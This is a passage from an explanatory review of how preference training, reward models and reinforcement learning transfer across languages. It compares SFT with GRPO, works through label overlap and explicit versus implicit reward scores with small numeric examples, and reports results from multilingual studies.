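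| Training language → test language | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| English → Chinese | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| German → Chinese | 0.57 | 1.05 |
| English → German | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Chinese → German | 0.62 | 0.87 |

Reinforcement learning also produced larger gains than SFT. English training raised average accuracy over the ten languages from 31.8% to 45.2% with SFT and to 62.7% with reinforcement learning. But neither method helped much in Swahili, where accuracy went from 7.3% to 6.9% with SFT and to 9.5% with reinforcement learning.

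SFT and GRPO also differed in learning rate and training data. SFT's learning rate was 20 times higher, so it may have changed the model more than necessary. SFT also trained on translated solutions, whereas GRPO trained on the policy's own. Errors and translationese in the translated solutions would hurt SFT most.

Huang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning worked better with non-English prompts. Training on German prompts reached an average of 71.5%, and a second model, SmolLM3-3B-Base, showed the same pattern. Huang and colleagues suggest that answering in a language other than the question's may help. But German training also beat English training on the English test, by 91.0% to 85.8%, so it seems to have produced a better policy in general, which isn't the same as better transfer. Dobler and colleagues found no such advantage on English puzzles, where German training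 raised scores by 23.8 points and English training by 25.9.

Translation gives a more mixed picture. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* used chrF as its reward, an automatic score for how many short character sequences a translation shares with a reference. A score of 1 is a perfect match. These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Base with dictionary entries, example sentences and grammar passages in the prompt:

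| Languages tested | Before training | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romansh varieties used in training | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Romansh varieties left out | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Five unrelated languages | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.27 |

SFT transferred well to close relatives of the training languages and did better there than reinforcement learning. Its average on the five unrelated languages fell because its scores dropped in four of them. Its score in the fifth, Kalamang, rose slightly from 0.26 to 0.29. In Kachin it scored 0.01, so low that the output may not have been in Kachin.

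Reinforcement learning mainly taught the model to use the reference material. That skill transferred to new languages, but the model still needed to be given information about each one. Without the reference material, the trained model scored 0.12 on the five unrelated languages, slightly below the untrained model's 0.13. In separate runs that left out the dictionary during both training and testing, the score for translation into Kalamang fell from 0.35 to 0.26. Leaving out the grammar passages lowered it only to 0.33.

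*Incentivizing Parametric Knowledge via Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found transfer between less closely related languages too, in the translation of proper names and other culturally specific terms. Training on translation into Arabic, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Chinese raised accuracy on these terms by 7.27 points in German, Spanish, French, Italian and Turkish. Training on the second group raised accuracy in the first by 6.28 points. Here the policy had to write in the new languages, but the measure covers only the terms, not the rest of the sentence.

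### Adding a judge that can see the English answer

An automatic check gives no guidance when every answer is wrong, which happens often in languages the model knows poorly. Sutawika, Swamy and colleagues (2026) added a judge to deal with this in *Gained In Translation*. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B by SFT on translated solutions to mathematics problems in 18 languages. Then they used reinforcement learning with three automatic rewards: for a correct answer, the right format, and writing at least 70% of the response in the target language.

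A fourth reward came from GPT-4o-mini, which compared the policy's answers in pairs. Each answer's reward was the share of comparisons it won. GPT-4o-mini also received a correct English solution and chose the answer closer to it, so it needed less knowledge of the target language. When both final answers were wrong, it identified the one with better reasoning 59.9% of the time with the English solution and 46.5% without it.

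They compared their model with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the developer's post-trained version of the same starting model, in eight languages outside their training set. Their model scored 58.3% against 39.9% on Belebele, a reading test, and 51.7% against 48.3% on mathematics. It also responded in the right language more often, 99.9% of the time against 93.4% on the reading test and 83.6% against 62.7% on mathematics.

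The new model's lead in reading is probably misleading. Guessing would score 25% on Belebele's four-option questions, yet Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 19.2% in Afrikaans and 16.6% in Tagalog, so it must often have failed to give an answer in the required form. The new model had the same trouble in Gujarati, where it scored 19.2% and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 30.6%. The new model's smaller lead in mathematics is more believable.

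Sutawika and colleagues don't report scores in the eight languages for the starting model or for a model trained on those languages, so their results can't show what share of its gain the policy kept. The results also don't show whether the judge helped in the eight languages. In the training languages, adding the judge raised accuracy from 65.3% to 72.5% on one mathematics test and from 44.5% to 56.8% on another, but lowered it slightly on the two tests outside mathematics.

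### Choosing which language to answer in

A policy can also learn a rule for choosing its language and apply it to new languages. In *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied bilingual users who mix two languages in their questions. Under their rule, the main language of the reply should be the user's first language, unless the user speaks both at a native level, in which case it should follow the question. The model had to work out the user's background from an earlier conversation.

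EXAONE-3.5-7.8B and Qwen-3.5-9B were trained on Korean–English conversations, first by SFT and then with GRPO. A program identified the main language of each reply and assigned the reward. The table shows how often the replies followed the rule. The Korean–English figures are for users who did not appear in training.

| Language pair | EXAONE | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Korean–English | 63.7% → 85.4% | 64.8% → 86.6% |
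| Korean–Chinese | 55.1% → 73.8% | 48.8% → 72.9% |

The models improved about as much on Korean–Chinese, which they had not been trained on, as on Korean–English. On Chinese–English, the trained models followed the rule 75.5% and 81.1% of the time, much more than the 35.0% that Dobler and colleagues found for matching an unseen prompt language. The two studies used different tasks, but their training also differed. Jang and colleagues included speakers of both languages in training, so a policy that always replied in Korean would have lost reward.

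Most of the improvement on Korean–English came from SFT, which reached 82.8% with EXAONE and 83.9% with Qwen before any reinforcement learning. GRPO without SFT left EXAONE at 63.5% and brought Qwen only to 67.4%. So reinforcement learning doesn't always work better than SFT, especially when the starting model seldom shows the desired behaviour.

The rule also only approximates what users want. When 25 Korean–English bilinguals chose suitable replies for various users, 70.6% of their choices followed the rule. The program that identified the main language agreed with two linguists on 75 to 77% of replies, and most of the disagreements were replies it couldn't classify.

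## Why might scoring an answer transfer more easily than writing one?

A reward model should usually score an answer and its translation the same, but a policy has to produce different words in each language. This explains why a model trained only on English may answer a French question in English. It explains less about preference-trained policies, which can already write French and mainly have to learn which answers people prefer.

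### Label overlap

Li and Murray (2023), in *Why Does Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation Fail?*, made this argument about ordinary fine-tuning on examples, without preferences or rewards. They treat every task as a choice between labels. When a model classifies a sentence, the labels might be "positive" and "negative". When it writes, it chooses each next word from its whole vocabulary, so every word in the vocabulary is a label.

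They then ask how often a sentence and its translation should get the same label:

label overlap = (translated pairs with the same correct label) / (all translated pairs)

For deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases, the overlap is 100%, because translation doesn't change the answer. For summarisation in five languages it is 0.13%, and the few matches are mainly numbers and names. Finding the answer to a question in a passage falls in between. In the test set Li and Murray used, about half the answers consist mainly of numbers, such as dates and times.

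Li and Murray argue that fine-tuning on English makes a model represent a sentence and its translation more alike. A rule learned in English will then work for the translation too if both should get the same label, but when the model has to write different words for each, the similarity makes it more likely to use the English ones.

Preference labels should overlap heavily across languages. Wu and colleagues assume this when they expect good English answers to remain good in Spanish translation. The native speakers who checked *M-RewardBench* almost always agreed with the original English labels, which is close to a direct measurement of the overlap. It would probably be lower for preferences about politeness or natural wording.

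### A scorer and a writer with the same representation

Suppose a model represents a text with just two numbers. The language number is +1 for English and −1 for French. For an answer, the content number is +1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. The question is "What is the opposite of hot?", and the possible answers are "cold" and "wet", or "froid" and "mouillé" in French. A reward model trained on English might learn this rule:

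score = 2 × content + 0.5 × language

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.5 | −1.5 | 4 |
| French | 1.5 | −2.5 | 4 |

Both French answers score one point lower than their English translations, but the difference between the right and wrong answers is the same. The reward model therefore ranks French answers as well as English ones, and would do so even without the language number.

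A policy reads the question and has to choose between "cold" and "froid". Suppose it uses this rule, where σ turns the log-odds into a probability:

log-odds of "cold" over "froid" = 3 × language

The log-odds of "cold" over "froid" are 3 for the English question, so the policy writes "cold" 95% of the time, and −3 for the French question, so it writes "froid" 95% of the time. If fine-tuning moves the French question's language number to 0, the policy answers that question in English half the time, and if the number moves all the way to +1, the policy answers in English 95% of the time.

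The scorer only needed the content number to mean the same thing in both languages, so fine-tuning didn't have to erase the language. The policy can also fail when the language number is intact. If English training adds 4 to the log-odds of English words whatever the prompt, the log-odds for the French question rise from −3 to 1, and the policy writes "cold" 73% of the time. The English examples don't discourage this, because English words are always correct in them.

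### The original experiments

Li and Murray tested their argument on mT5-base, a model with 580 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Its encoder represents the input, and its decoder writes the output. They averaged the encoder's internal states over each sentence and calculated the cosine similarity between the averages for a sentence and its translation. The similarity is 1 if the two averages point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

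Fine-tuning on English raised this similarity whether the task was classification or summarisation. The table shows how the similarity correlated with performance in German, Spanish, French and Chinese:

| Task | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | 0.89 |
| Identifying paraphrases | 0.91 |
| Writing titles | −0.37 |
| Completing stories | −0.39 |
| Summarising | −0.33 |

The signs fit the argument. But the correlations for writing are much weaker, so similarity leaves most of the variation in writing quality unexplained.

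The errors also fit this explanation. Given a Chinese text about giving up alcohol, the fine-tuned model wrote a relevant summary, but in English, with advice to speak to a doctor.

With the total amount of data held constant, training on English and Chinese together gave better summaries than English alone in 13 of the 15 languages left out of training. Li and Murray report that their method reduced wrong-language output by 68% across the writing tasks. A second training language doesn't always help, though. Adding Chinese to English improved titles in Spanish and French, but adding German instead made them worse.

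Always writing in English no longer works on the training examples when there are two training languages. Similarly, always reasoning in one language didn't work when Dobler and colleagues trained on 11 languages.

Li and Murray also tried picking the saved version of the model with the lowest similarity. Its Chinese summaries scored 26.5, compared with 22.4 for the version that did best in English. But similarity rises during fine-tuning, so the method may simply favour earlier versions, which have changed less since pretraining.

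### How far does careful tuning solve the problem?

Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024), in *Key ingredients for effective zero-shot cross-lingual knowledge transfer in generative tasks*, showed that models fine-tuned on English at high learning rates answered in English whatever the language of the input, while those trained at lower rates almost always used the right language.

The table compares mT5 models fine-tuned on English examples with models fine-tuned on translations of those examples into the test languages. Summaries are scored by the word pairs they share with a reference summary, and answers by the words they share with the correct answer.

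| Model and task | English examples | Translated examples |
|---|---|---|
| mT5-base, summaries | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| mT5-large, summaries | 9.9 | 10.8 |
| mT5-base, answers | 59.4 | 53.9 |
| mT5-large, answers | 69.8 | 63.6 |

So a model trained on English examples can write answers in another language almost as well as a model trained on translations, or better. But two features of the experiment favoured the English-trained models. They had first been trained to continue ordinary text in the test languages, and machine translation sometimes turned one-word answers into short sentences, which probably weakened the models trained on translations.

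The learning rate probably doesn't fully explain Li and Murray's results. They used 0.00007, slightly below the 0.0001 that Chirkova and Nikoulina chose for mT5-base, although the two studies used different data.

Chirkova and Nikoulina also found that adding Japanese and Arabic examples raised mT5-base's summary score from 8.0 to 9.0. The model had already used the right language 99.7% of the time, so the extra languages must have improved something else. mBART, a model of similar size, showed no such gain.

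Larger chat models show the same pattern. In *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models*, Chirkova (2024) found that models tuned only on English instructions could give helpful answers in the right language if there was enough tuning data and the settings suited multilingual use. But the answers were often factually wrong and occasionally not fluent.

### Wrong-language output in newer models

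Leading models from 2025 seldom used the wrong script. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) tested them on tasks that called for non-Latin scripts. Stray Latin letters appeared in 0.35% of Claude Sonnet 4's responses, 0.67% of GPT-5-Chat's and 5.07% of Qwen3-235B's. The test can't detect confusion between languages that share a script, such as Spanish and Portuguese.

Further training can make a model answer in the wrong language again, and that language isn't always the one used in the training. *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025) describes a Qwen2 model that was trained to forget certain information using only English data. Afterwards it answered mostly in Chinese, whatever the language of the question. Llama 2 didn't change language after the same kind of training. Unlearning makes particular English answers less likely, which might be why Qwen2 didn't drift into English.

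An answer in the wrong language can still have the right content. In *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (2026), researchers put an irrelevant Hindi sentence before a question, and Llama 3.1 8B switched to Hindi script in 58% of its answers. The model had answered 148 of those questions correctly without the Hindi sentence, and 120 of its 148 switched answers to them still had the right meaning. The other four models instead became more likely to decline to answer.

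### Does the argument fit preference training?

Label overlap compares the complete outputs of a task. But a policy can usually write French before preference training starts, so the training only has to change which French answers it favours. If it learns from English examples to explain its reasoning or to refuse a dangerous request, the same lesson applies in French. What the policy has to learn can therefore be almost the same across languages, even though it writes different words in each.

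The toxicity experiment by Li, Yong and Bach supports this, because English preference training tended to work best in languages where the model's representations matched sentences well to their English translations. In Li and Murray's writing tasks, by contrast, similarity to English was associated with worse results.

Label overlap is therefore a good reason to expect an English-trained policy to switch to English, but a weaker reason to expect it to lose what it learned about good answers.

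### Do similar representations help reward models?

Li and Murray's results suggest that reward models should benefit from representing translations of the same text similarly. But Hong and colleagues found that the reward models whose representations became most alike were also less accurate.

The two studies' formulas measure nearly the same thing. Hong and colleagues calculated f, the largest singular value's share of the total, for five versions of a passage. If the five representations have equal length and every pair has the same cosine similarity c, then

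f = √(1 + 4c) / (√(1 + 4c) + 4√(1 − c))

A cosine of 0.5 gives an f of 0.38, and a cosine of 0.9 gives 0.63. The formulas can give different results when the lengths differ, because f also rises if one language's representation is much longer than the others.

Li and Murray applied these formulas to the encoder's states, averaged over a whole sentence, while Hong and colleagues applied them to the final state of a decoder-only model after reward training.

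More seriously, both measures compare a text only with its own translations, so they can't show whether a reward model distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. A reward model that represented right and wrong answers very differently, but each answer identically in all five languages, would get the maximum on both measures and could rank answers perfectly. A reward model that represented every answer identically would also get the maximum, but it couldn't rank anything.

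The Korean-trained reward model could have moved in either direction. To tell which, we would need to know whether its representations of different passages stayed distinct. Matching sentences to their translations, as in the toxicity study, is a better test because it fails if the model represents all sentences alike.

Representing different languages similarly can also help a model translate between language pairs it wasn't trained on. In *The Missing Ingredient in Zero-Shot Neural Machine Translation*, Arivazhagan, Bapna and colleagues (2019) trained a model to translate between English and French and between English and German, then tested it between French and German. Although a special token specified the output language, only 60% of the model's German-to-French output was in French, and 54% of its French-to-German output was in German. When they trained the encoder to represent sentences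 and their English translations alike, direct translation became as good as translating through English. Removing information about the input language therefore doesn't have to harm writing if the model learns the output language from another signal.

### Shared and language-specific layers

A language model processes text through a series of layers. According to *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026), recent work finds that the early layers process text in language-specific ways, the middle layers use representations shared across languages, and the final layers generate language-specific output.

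Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, tested how well a judgment transfers between languages at each layer of a model. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal states, to detect questions with a false premise, such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?" They trained each probe in one language and tested it in seven others. With Qwen2.5-7B, transfer was worst at layer 3, best at layer 19 and weaker in the final layers. Even at layer 19, the English-trained probe's accuracy fell from 89% in English to 79% in Khmer.

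Much of the difference between languages was a constant shift, and correcting for it improved transfer. A probe that judges one question at a time needs this correction because the shift can push every Khmer question to the wrong side of the probe's threshold. When a reward model compares two Khmer answers, the shift affects both and cancels out, so no correction is needed.

The middle layers are shared across languages, but they still encode which language a sentence is in. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) ran 400,000 sentences, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French, through Llama 3.2 1B. In the first, middle and last layers, the representations of at least 98% of the sentences were closer to the average for their own language than to the average for either of the others. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry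 in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) reports that, in six models, probes identified the language with over 90% accuracy in every layer after the initial embedding. Neither result rules out shared content, because a representation can encode both content and language.

Some languages share less of a model's internal representation than others. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025), the representations of five languages moved towards a common region in the middle layers of Llama 3 8B, but those of Japanese and Korean never fully reached it.

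An explicit reward model normally computes its score from the last layer, where representations of different languages have separated again, so it doesn't automatically benefit from the shared middle layers. Reward training could preserve the shared information through the last layer, since the model no longer has to produce words there, but these studies didn't test reward models.

### Losing the answer in the last step

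A policy has to produce words, and it can lose a correct answer while doing so. Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, measured how often this happens when models translate single words. They had Aya 23 8B and Llama 3.1 8B translate words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 target languages. They used the logit lens, which turns the state at an intermediate layer into words as if it were the last layer.

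Llama's final answer was correct 35.0% of the time. In about 59% of its failures, an intermediate layer had produced the right word in another language, often English. The share was 91.1% when Llama translated from Spanish into Marathi.

The method probably overstates the problem because it counts a success if any intermediate layer produces the right word in any of the languages other than the source. For factual questions, *Paths Not Taken* (2025) attributes only 21.7% of errors to a failure to convert a correct English answer into the target language.

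This last step can also improve. On four language pairs, Llama 3.1 70B found the right word internally about as often as the 8B model, but gave it in the right language more often. *PolyFact* (2026) examined a model trained with GRPO to give consistent answers across languages. In the examples it analyses, the original model ranked the correct word high in English but low in the target language, and training moved the target-language word to the top.

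A reward model avoids this step, but it still has to represent the meaning of the answer it scores. Aya reached the right meaning at some intermediate layer 84.6% of the time for Spanish words and 25.3% of the time for Telugu words. A reward model built on Aya would probably have trouble with Telugu too.

### Can preferences be read from a model's internal states?

A scorer would have little to learn if the language model already represented good and bad answers differently. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) found that models do this even before preference training. Their linear probes, trained to tell chosen answers from rejected ones, were most accurate in the middle-to-late layers.

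On conversations in German, French, Spanish, Chinese, Russian, Italian and Japanese, the probes reached 65 to 69%. This may be close to what is possible, since people often disagree about preferences. On a widely used English dataset, probes scored 58 to 62%, while human annotators agreed with each other about 63% of the time.

But Galatolo and Beloucif don't report training a probe in one language and testing it in another. Their results show that preferences are readable in each of the seven languages, but not whether one scoring rule works for all of them.

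The best evidence for a single rule concerns grammar. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained a probe to distinguish English sentences from scrambled versions, then tested it on six other languages. With Gemma 2 9B, the probe scored a random grammatical sentence above a random ungrammatical one 71% of the time on average, compared with 58% for the model's own probabilities. So the model's internal states contained information about grammar that its word probabilities didn't fully reflect. The probabilities did better than the probe on pairs of nearly identical Dutch sentences, and at identifying the more plausible of two grammatical English sentences.

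Galatolo and Beloucif found a similar gap between models' internal states and their written verdicts. On one English dataset, Qwen3 0.6B chose the better answer 49.8% of the time when asked directly, while a probe on its internal states was right 75.3% of the time. For the larger Gemma 3 4B, asking directly was more accurate than probing on that dataset, at 85.0% compared with 77.7%. But on the dataset where probes scored 58 to 62%, no model clearly beat chance when asked directly, not even Qwen3 14B, at 47.2%.

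They also found that a scorer can learn from very few labels. They trained some policies directly by DPO on 500 labelled English pairs. For the others, they trained a probe on 500 labelled pairs, used it to label up to 50,000 more, and trained the policy on those. The policies trained on the probe's labels won more comparisons in four of five models. With Qwen3 14B, they won 47.0% and lost 28.6%.

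Preference training can also make some preferences harder to detect inside a model. In tests on PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries, the pretrained Llama 3.2 1B clearly separated chosen from rejected answers internally, but its preference-trained version separated them much less. A reward model built on the preference-trained version might therefore start with less information about what those people want.

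## Is judging easier to transfer because it is easier than writing, or because of how the score is computed?

Good evidence from English supports both explanations, but neither fully accounts for results in other languages. Judging seems to take less training than writing, which helps explain why a policy might write poor Swahili, but not why it would lose what it learned from preferences. How a reward model computes its score matters a great deal when the wording of an answer changes, but apparently less when the language changes.

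### The argument that checking is easier

Training a reward model and then training the policy on its own scored answers usually produces a better policy than running DPO directly on preference pairs. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines why this happens even though the reward model contains no human judgments beyond those in the pairs. It proves that both methods lead to the same policy if optimisation is perfect and the reward models can represent exactly the same scores as the policies.

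In practice they found a large gap. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts with DPO, and trained reward models from the same starting models on the same pairs. Then they sampled 25 summaries per post, used the reward model to pick the best and the worst, and ran DPO on those pairs instead. The win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than with DPO on the original pairs, however much preference data they used.

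Their explanation has four steps:

1. For many tasks, a rule that scores answers well is simpler than a rule that writes good answers.
2. Neural networks tend to learn simple rules from fewer examples, even when they are large enough to represent complicated ones.
3. A given set of preference pairs may therefore be enough to learn a good reward model but not enough to learn a good policy directly.
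4. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that do well under a simple reward model, which excludes many bad ones.

Writing is harder partly because a policy has to choose each word before the answer is complete. Suppose the reward is 3 for "ice cold", 2 for "very cold", and 0 for "ice wet" or "very wet". A reward model only has to score these finished answers. A policy has to value the first word by every ending that could follow it:

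value of "ice" = ln(e³ + e⁰) = 3.05

value of "very" = ln(e² + e⁰) = 2.13

Swamy and colleagues analyse an objective that also rewards variety, and under that objective the policy should start with "ice" 72% of the time. An answer of several hundred words has an enormous number of possible endings.

For summaries, the evidence that scoring is simpler comes from model size. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as reward models of the same size, and larger ones did no better. (Limited or noisy preference data could also produce this result, since a larger reward model would then have nothing more to learn.)

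Swamy and colleagues also tried tasks where scoring should have no advantage over writing. With two-word summaries, the extra round of DPO on scored answers gained at most about 1 point. They then used ROUGE-L as the reward, which counts the words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one. A good scorer would have to know the human summary, and a model that knew it could write it out. The extra round brought no gain here. Both results fit the argument, although two-word summaries may leave less room for improvement.

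### Recognising a fact before recalling it

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for a fictional disease, and trained eight models from four families on ten differently worded statements of each fact. They then asked the models either to supply the answer or to decide whether a proposed answer was correct. All eight models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it.

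When Davidson and colleagues continued training on unrelated facts, the models quickly stopped producing the invented answers, but their ability to recognise them declined more slowly and levelled off higher. Similarly, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash could often recognise real share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from events with too little coverage for the models to recall the figures.

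Producing an answer is more demanding than recognising it, though, because the model has to rank it above every alternative, rather than just above the wrong one it is shown.

Some of this durability also comes from a failure to reject wrong answers. After being trained on a new answer to a factual question, the models switched to writing the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. A reward model equally slow to reject wrong answers would be a poor guide for a policy.

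Davidson and colleagues also warn against treating all such gaps as one phenomenon. They distinguish between recalling facts, solving problems whose solutions are easy to check, and matters of taste, where a model may prefer better writing than it can produce. Preferences between chat answers involve all three, so a result about facts covers only part of what a reward model does.

### What would this mean for a new language?

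Neither study tested transfer between languages. To apply the argument to French, we must also assume that a simple scoring rule learned in English works on French answers. Simplicity doesn't guarantee this. The rule "prefer answers that contain the word *because*" is simple but useless in French. Swamy and colleagues doubt that reward models or policies generalise very well to unfamiliar data.

The argument is most convincing for languages that a model reads better than it writes. A reward model doesn't need the separate skill of writing fluent Telugu, so it avoids the translation failures that Bafna and colleagues found. However, they always gave the instructions in English, which may have made English words more likely to appear in the intermediate layers.

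By analogy with Davidson and colleagues' results, the difference between judging and writing should be largest in languages with a moderate amount of training text, because a model can do neither with very little text and both with plenty. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction on reward models and policies.

But a policy that writes a language poorly can still gain from preference training in another language. For example, its Telugu might be clumsy before training on English preferences and slightly less clumsy afterwards. If judging is easier than writing, that would explain why the policy starts low in Telugu. It would explain a small gain only if what the policy learned in English depended on skills it lacks in Telugu.

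Judging can also be the weak point. *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (2026) examined why two models, Qwen3-8B and a Llama model, solved fewer mathematics problems in Japanese than in English. A model's Japanese samples often included the right answer, but a majority vote among them picked a wrong one. Adding votes from the model's answers to the same problems in two other languages recovered 63.2% of what perfect selection would have added in Japanese for one model and 88.4% for the other. Much of these models' shortfall in Japanese therefore came from choosing answers rather than producing them, though a majority vote is a crude way to choose and a good reward model might do better.

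### Two ways to compute a score

Razin and colleagues, in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, offer a different explanation, which has nothing to do with how hard writing is. They compared explicit and implicit reward models that start from the same language model and learn from the same preference pairs with the same loss. Only the formula for the score differs:

explicit score = u · h(x, y)

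implicit score = β × ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

x is the prompt, y is the answer, and h(x, y) is the list of numbers that represents them at the model's last layer. u is a list of learned weights. The dot product multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results. π(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to the answer, π_ref(y | x) is the probability it assigned before training, and β is a constant.

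The explicit score depends only on the answer's representation. The implicit score, which DPO trains, is a sum with one term for each token, because the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

### What one English example changes

To see how each score generalises, Razin and colleagues worked out how a single training step on one preference pair changes the score of some other answer. They assumed that training leaves the representations fixed and adjusts only the final layer. For an explicit reward model:

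change in score = η × g × h(new) · (h(chosen) − h(rejected))

η is the learning rate. g is σ(r_rejected − r_chosen), which is close to 1 if the model ranks the pair badly wrong and close to 0 if it already ranks it correctly by a wide margin. The new answer's score rises if its representation is more like the chosen answer's than the rejected one's, even if it shares no words with either.

The two-number representation from the previous section shows what this means for French. The question is "What is the opposite of hot?", and the training pair marks "cold" as better than "wet". The difference between their representations is (2, 0), because they differ in content but not in language. With η = 0.1 and g = 0.5:

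| Answer | Content number | Language number | Change in explicit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold | +1 | +1 | +0.1 |
| wet | −1 | +1 | −0.1 |
| froid | +1 | −1 | +0.1 |
| mouillé | −1 | −1 | −0.1 |

After training on one English example, the reward model ranks the French answers correctly. If the model were worse at French, so that the French content numbers were only +0.2 and −0.2, the changes would be +0.02 and −0.02. The ranking would still be right, but by a much smaller margin. If the model couldn't process French at all, both content numbers would be 0, and training on the English example wouldn't help it rank these answers.

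For an implicit reward model, the change is a sum over every pairing of a token in the new answer with a token in a training answer:

change in score ≈ η × g × β² × (sum over tokens of the chosen answer − sum over tokens of the rejected answer)

each term = ρ × h(text before the new token) · h(text before the training token)

ρ = (1 if the tokens are identical, otherwise 0) − p − q + s

p is the probability of the new token in the training token's place, and q is the probability of the training token in the new token's place. s is the chance that the model would write the same token in both places if it sampled one for each.

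Suppose "yes" and "sure" each have a probability of 0.4 in both places, and the remaining 0.2 is spread thinly over other words. Then s is about 0.32. If both tokens are "yes", ρ is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.32 = 0.52. If one is "yes" and the other is "sure", ρ is −0.48. Training the model to prefer "yes" therefore lowers the score of "sure", even though the two words mean the same thing.

Razin and colleagues don't work through translation, but the formula suggests that English training should do little to raise or lower French scores, except through names, numbers and other tokens that the languages share. "Froid" is very unlikely in an English sentence and "cold" is very unlikely in a French one, so p, q and s are all close to 0, and so is ρ. An implicit reward model might therefore rank paraphrases backwards, but it would mostly fail to learn about translations.

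### A theorem about unseen words

Razin and colleagues also proved that there are conditions under which an implicit reward model can't generalise to new words at all. The theorem assumes that:

- training changes only the final layer, so the representations stay fixed
- every answer is one token long
- both kinds of reward model are able to rank the whole training set correctly

With a small enough learning rate, both reward models then learn the training set perfectly. On pairs of answers that don't appear in the training set, the implicit reward model's accuracy stays at exactly 50% throughout training. Let u* be the direction that separates chosen from rejected training answers by the widest margin. The explicit reward model eventually ranks correctly every pair that u* ranks correctly. If the representations of French and English answers are organised in the same way, this can include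 every French pair.

In the example, training on "cold" and "wet" changes only the output weights for those two words. The probabilities of "froid" and "mouillé" may both rise or both fall, because all probabilities must add up to 1. But they change by the same factor, so their implicit scores remain tied.

The same reasoning applies to the policy. If the odds between "froid" and "mouillé" never change, DPO on English has taught the model nothing about which of the two to write. Yang and colleagues found that real policies do improve in French after DPO on English, so the theorem can't describe ordinary training. DPO normally adjusts every layer, and some of its changes to the earlier layers must affect both languages.

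### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

To test their theory with all layers trained, Razin and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on four small models. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen answers expressed agreement, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and the rejected ones expressed disagreement, such as "My judgement: no". After training, they tested the models on paraphrases of these answers, such as "My response would be absolutely" and "I lean toward nope".

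Both kinds of reward model ranked all the original answers correctly. On the paraphrases, the explicit ones were still right 100% of the time, while the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. The implicit models had learned to rank the new answers backwards, as the negative values of ρ predict. The setting is artificial, with only a handful of different answers, so it shows the effect in an extreme form.

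A more realistic experiment used 2,000 English pairs from UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, and six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the answers to 200 test prompts and translated them into French and Spanish. Razin and colleagues also tested a third kind of scorer, which asks the model whether the answer is correct and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. The numbers in brackets are the share of the English margin above 50% that remained:

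| Test | Explicit | Implicit | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original English answers | 75.2% | 64.6% | 71.4% |
| Paraphrased | 68.7% (0.74) | 57.9% (0.54) | 66.7% (0.78) |
| French | 64.5% (0.58) | 61.6% (0.79) | 66.0% (0.75) |
| Spanish | 66.2% (0.64) | 61.2% (0.77) | 67.2% (0.80) |
| Average of the three changed versions | 66.5% | 60.2% | 66.6% |
| Average of three mathematics and code tests | 62.1% | 72.0% | 61.6% |

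Paraphrasing hurt the implicit reward models more than the explicit ones, as the theory predicts, but translation did not. The explicit models were still more accurate in every language, but their lead shrank from 10.6 points in English to 2.9 in French and 5.0 in Spanish. The implicit models therefore transferred better relative to their accuracy in English.

The French lead of 2.9 points is also small for a test of this size, at about six pairs out of 200. The explicit model was more accurate in 13 of the 18 French comparisons (six models with three random seeds each) and in 16 of the 18 Spanish ones. But the comparisons all used the same 200 prompts, so they are much weaker evidence than 18 separate tests.

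*M-RewardBench*, which covers many more languages, doesn't show a clear advantage for explicit scores either. Both kinds of scoring model lost much more accuracy outside English than models that gave their verdict in words. The "Yes" scorer also held up well in French and Spanish. It outputs the same word whatever the language of the answer, so its labels overlap fully across languages, which Li and Murray considered important for transfer.

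Razin and colleagues translated only the answers and left the prompts in English. This may have made the test easier for implicit reward models, since Yang and colleagues' implicit score worked better with English prompts. That score agreed with GPT-4o on 71% of English pairs. In their four other languages, it kept 70% of its English margin above chance when the prompts were in English, and 29% when the prompts were in the same language as the answers. French had one of the largest differences, with 69% agreement for English prompts and 57% for French prompts. The explicit reward model's lead in French might therefore have been larger if Razin and colleagues had translated the prompts too.

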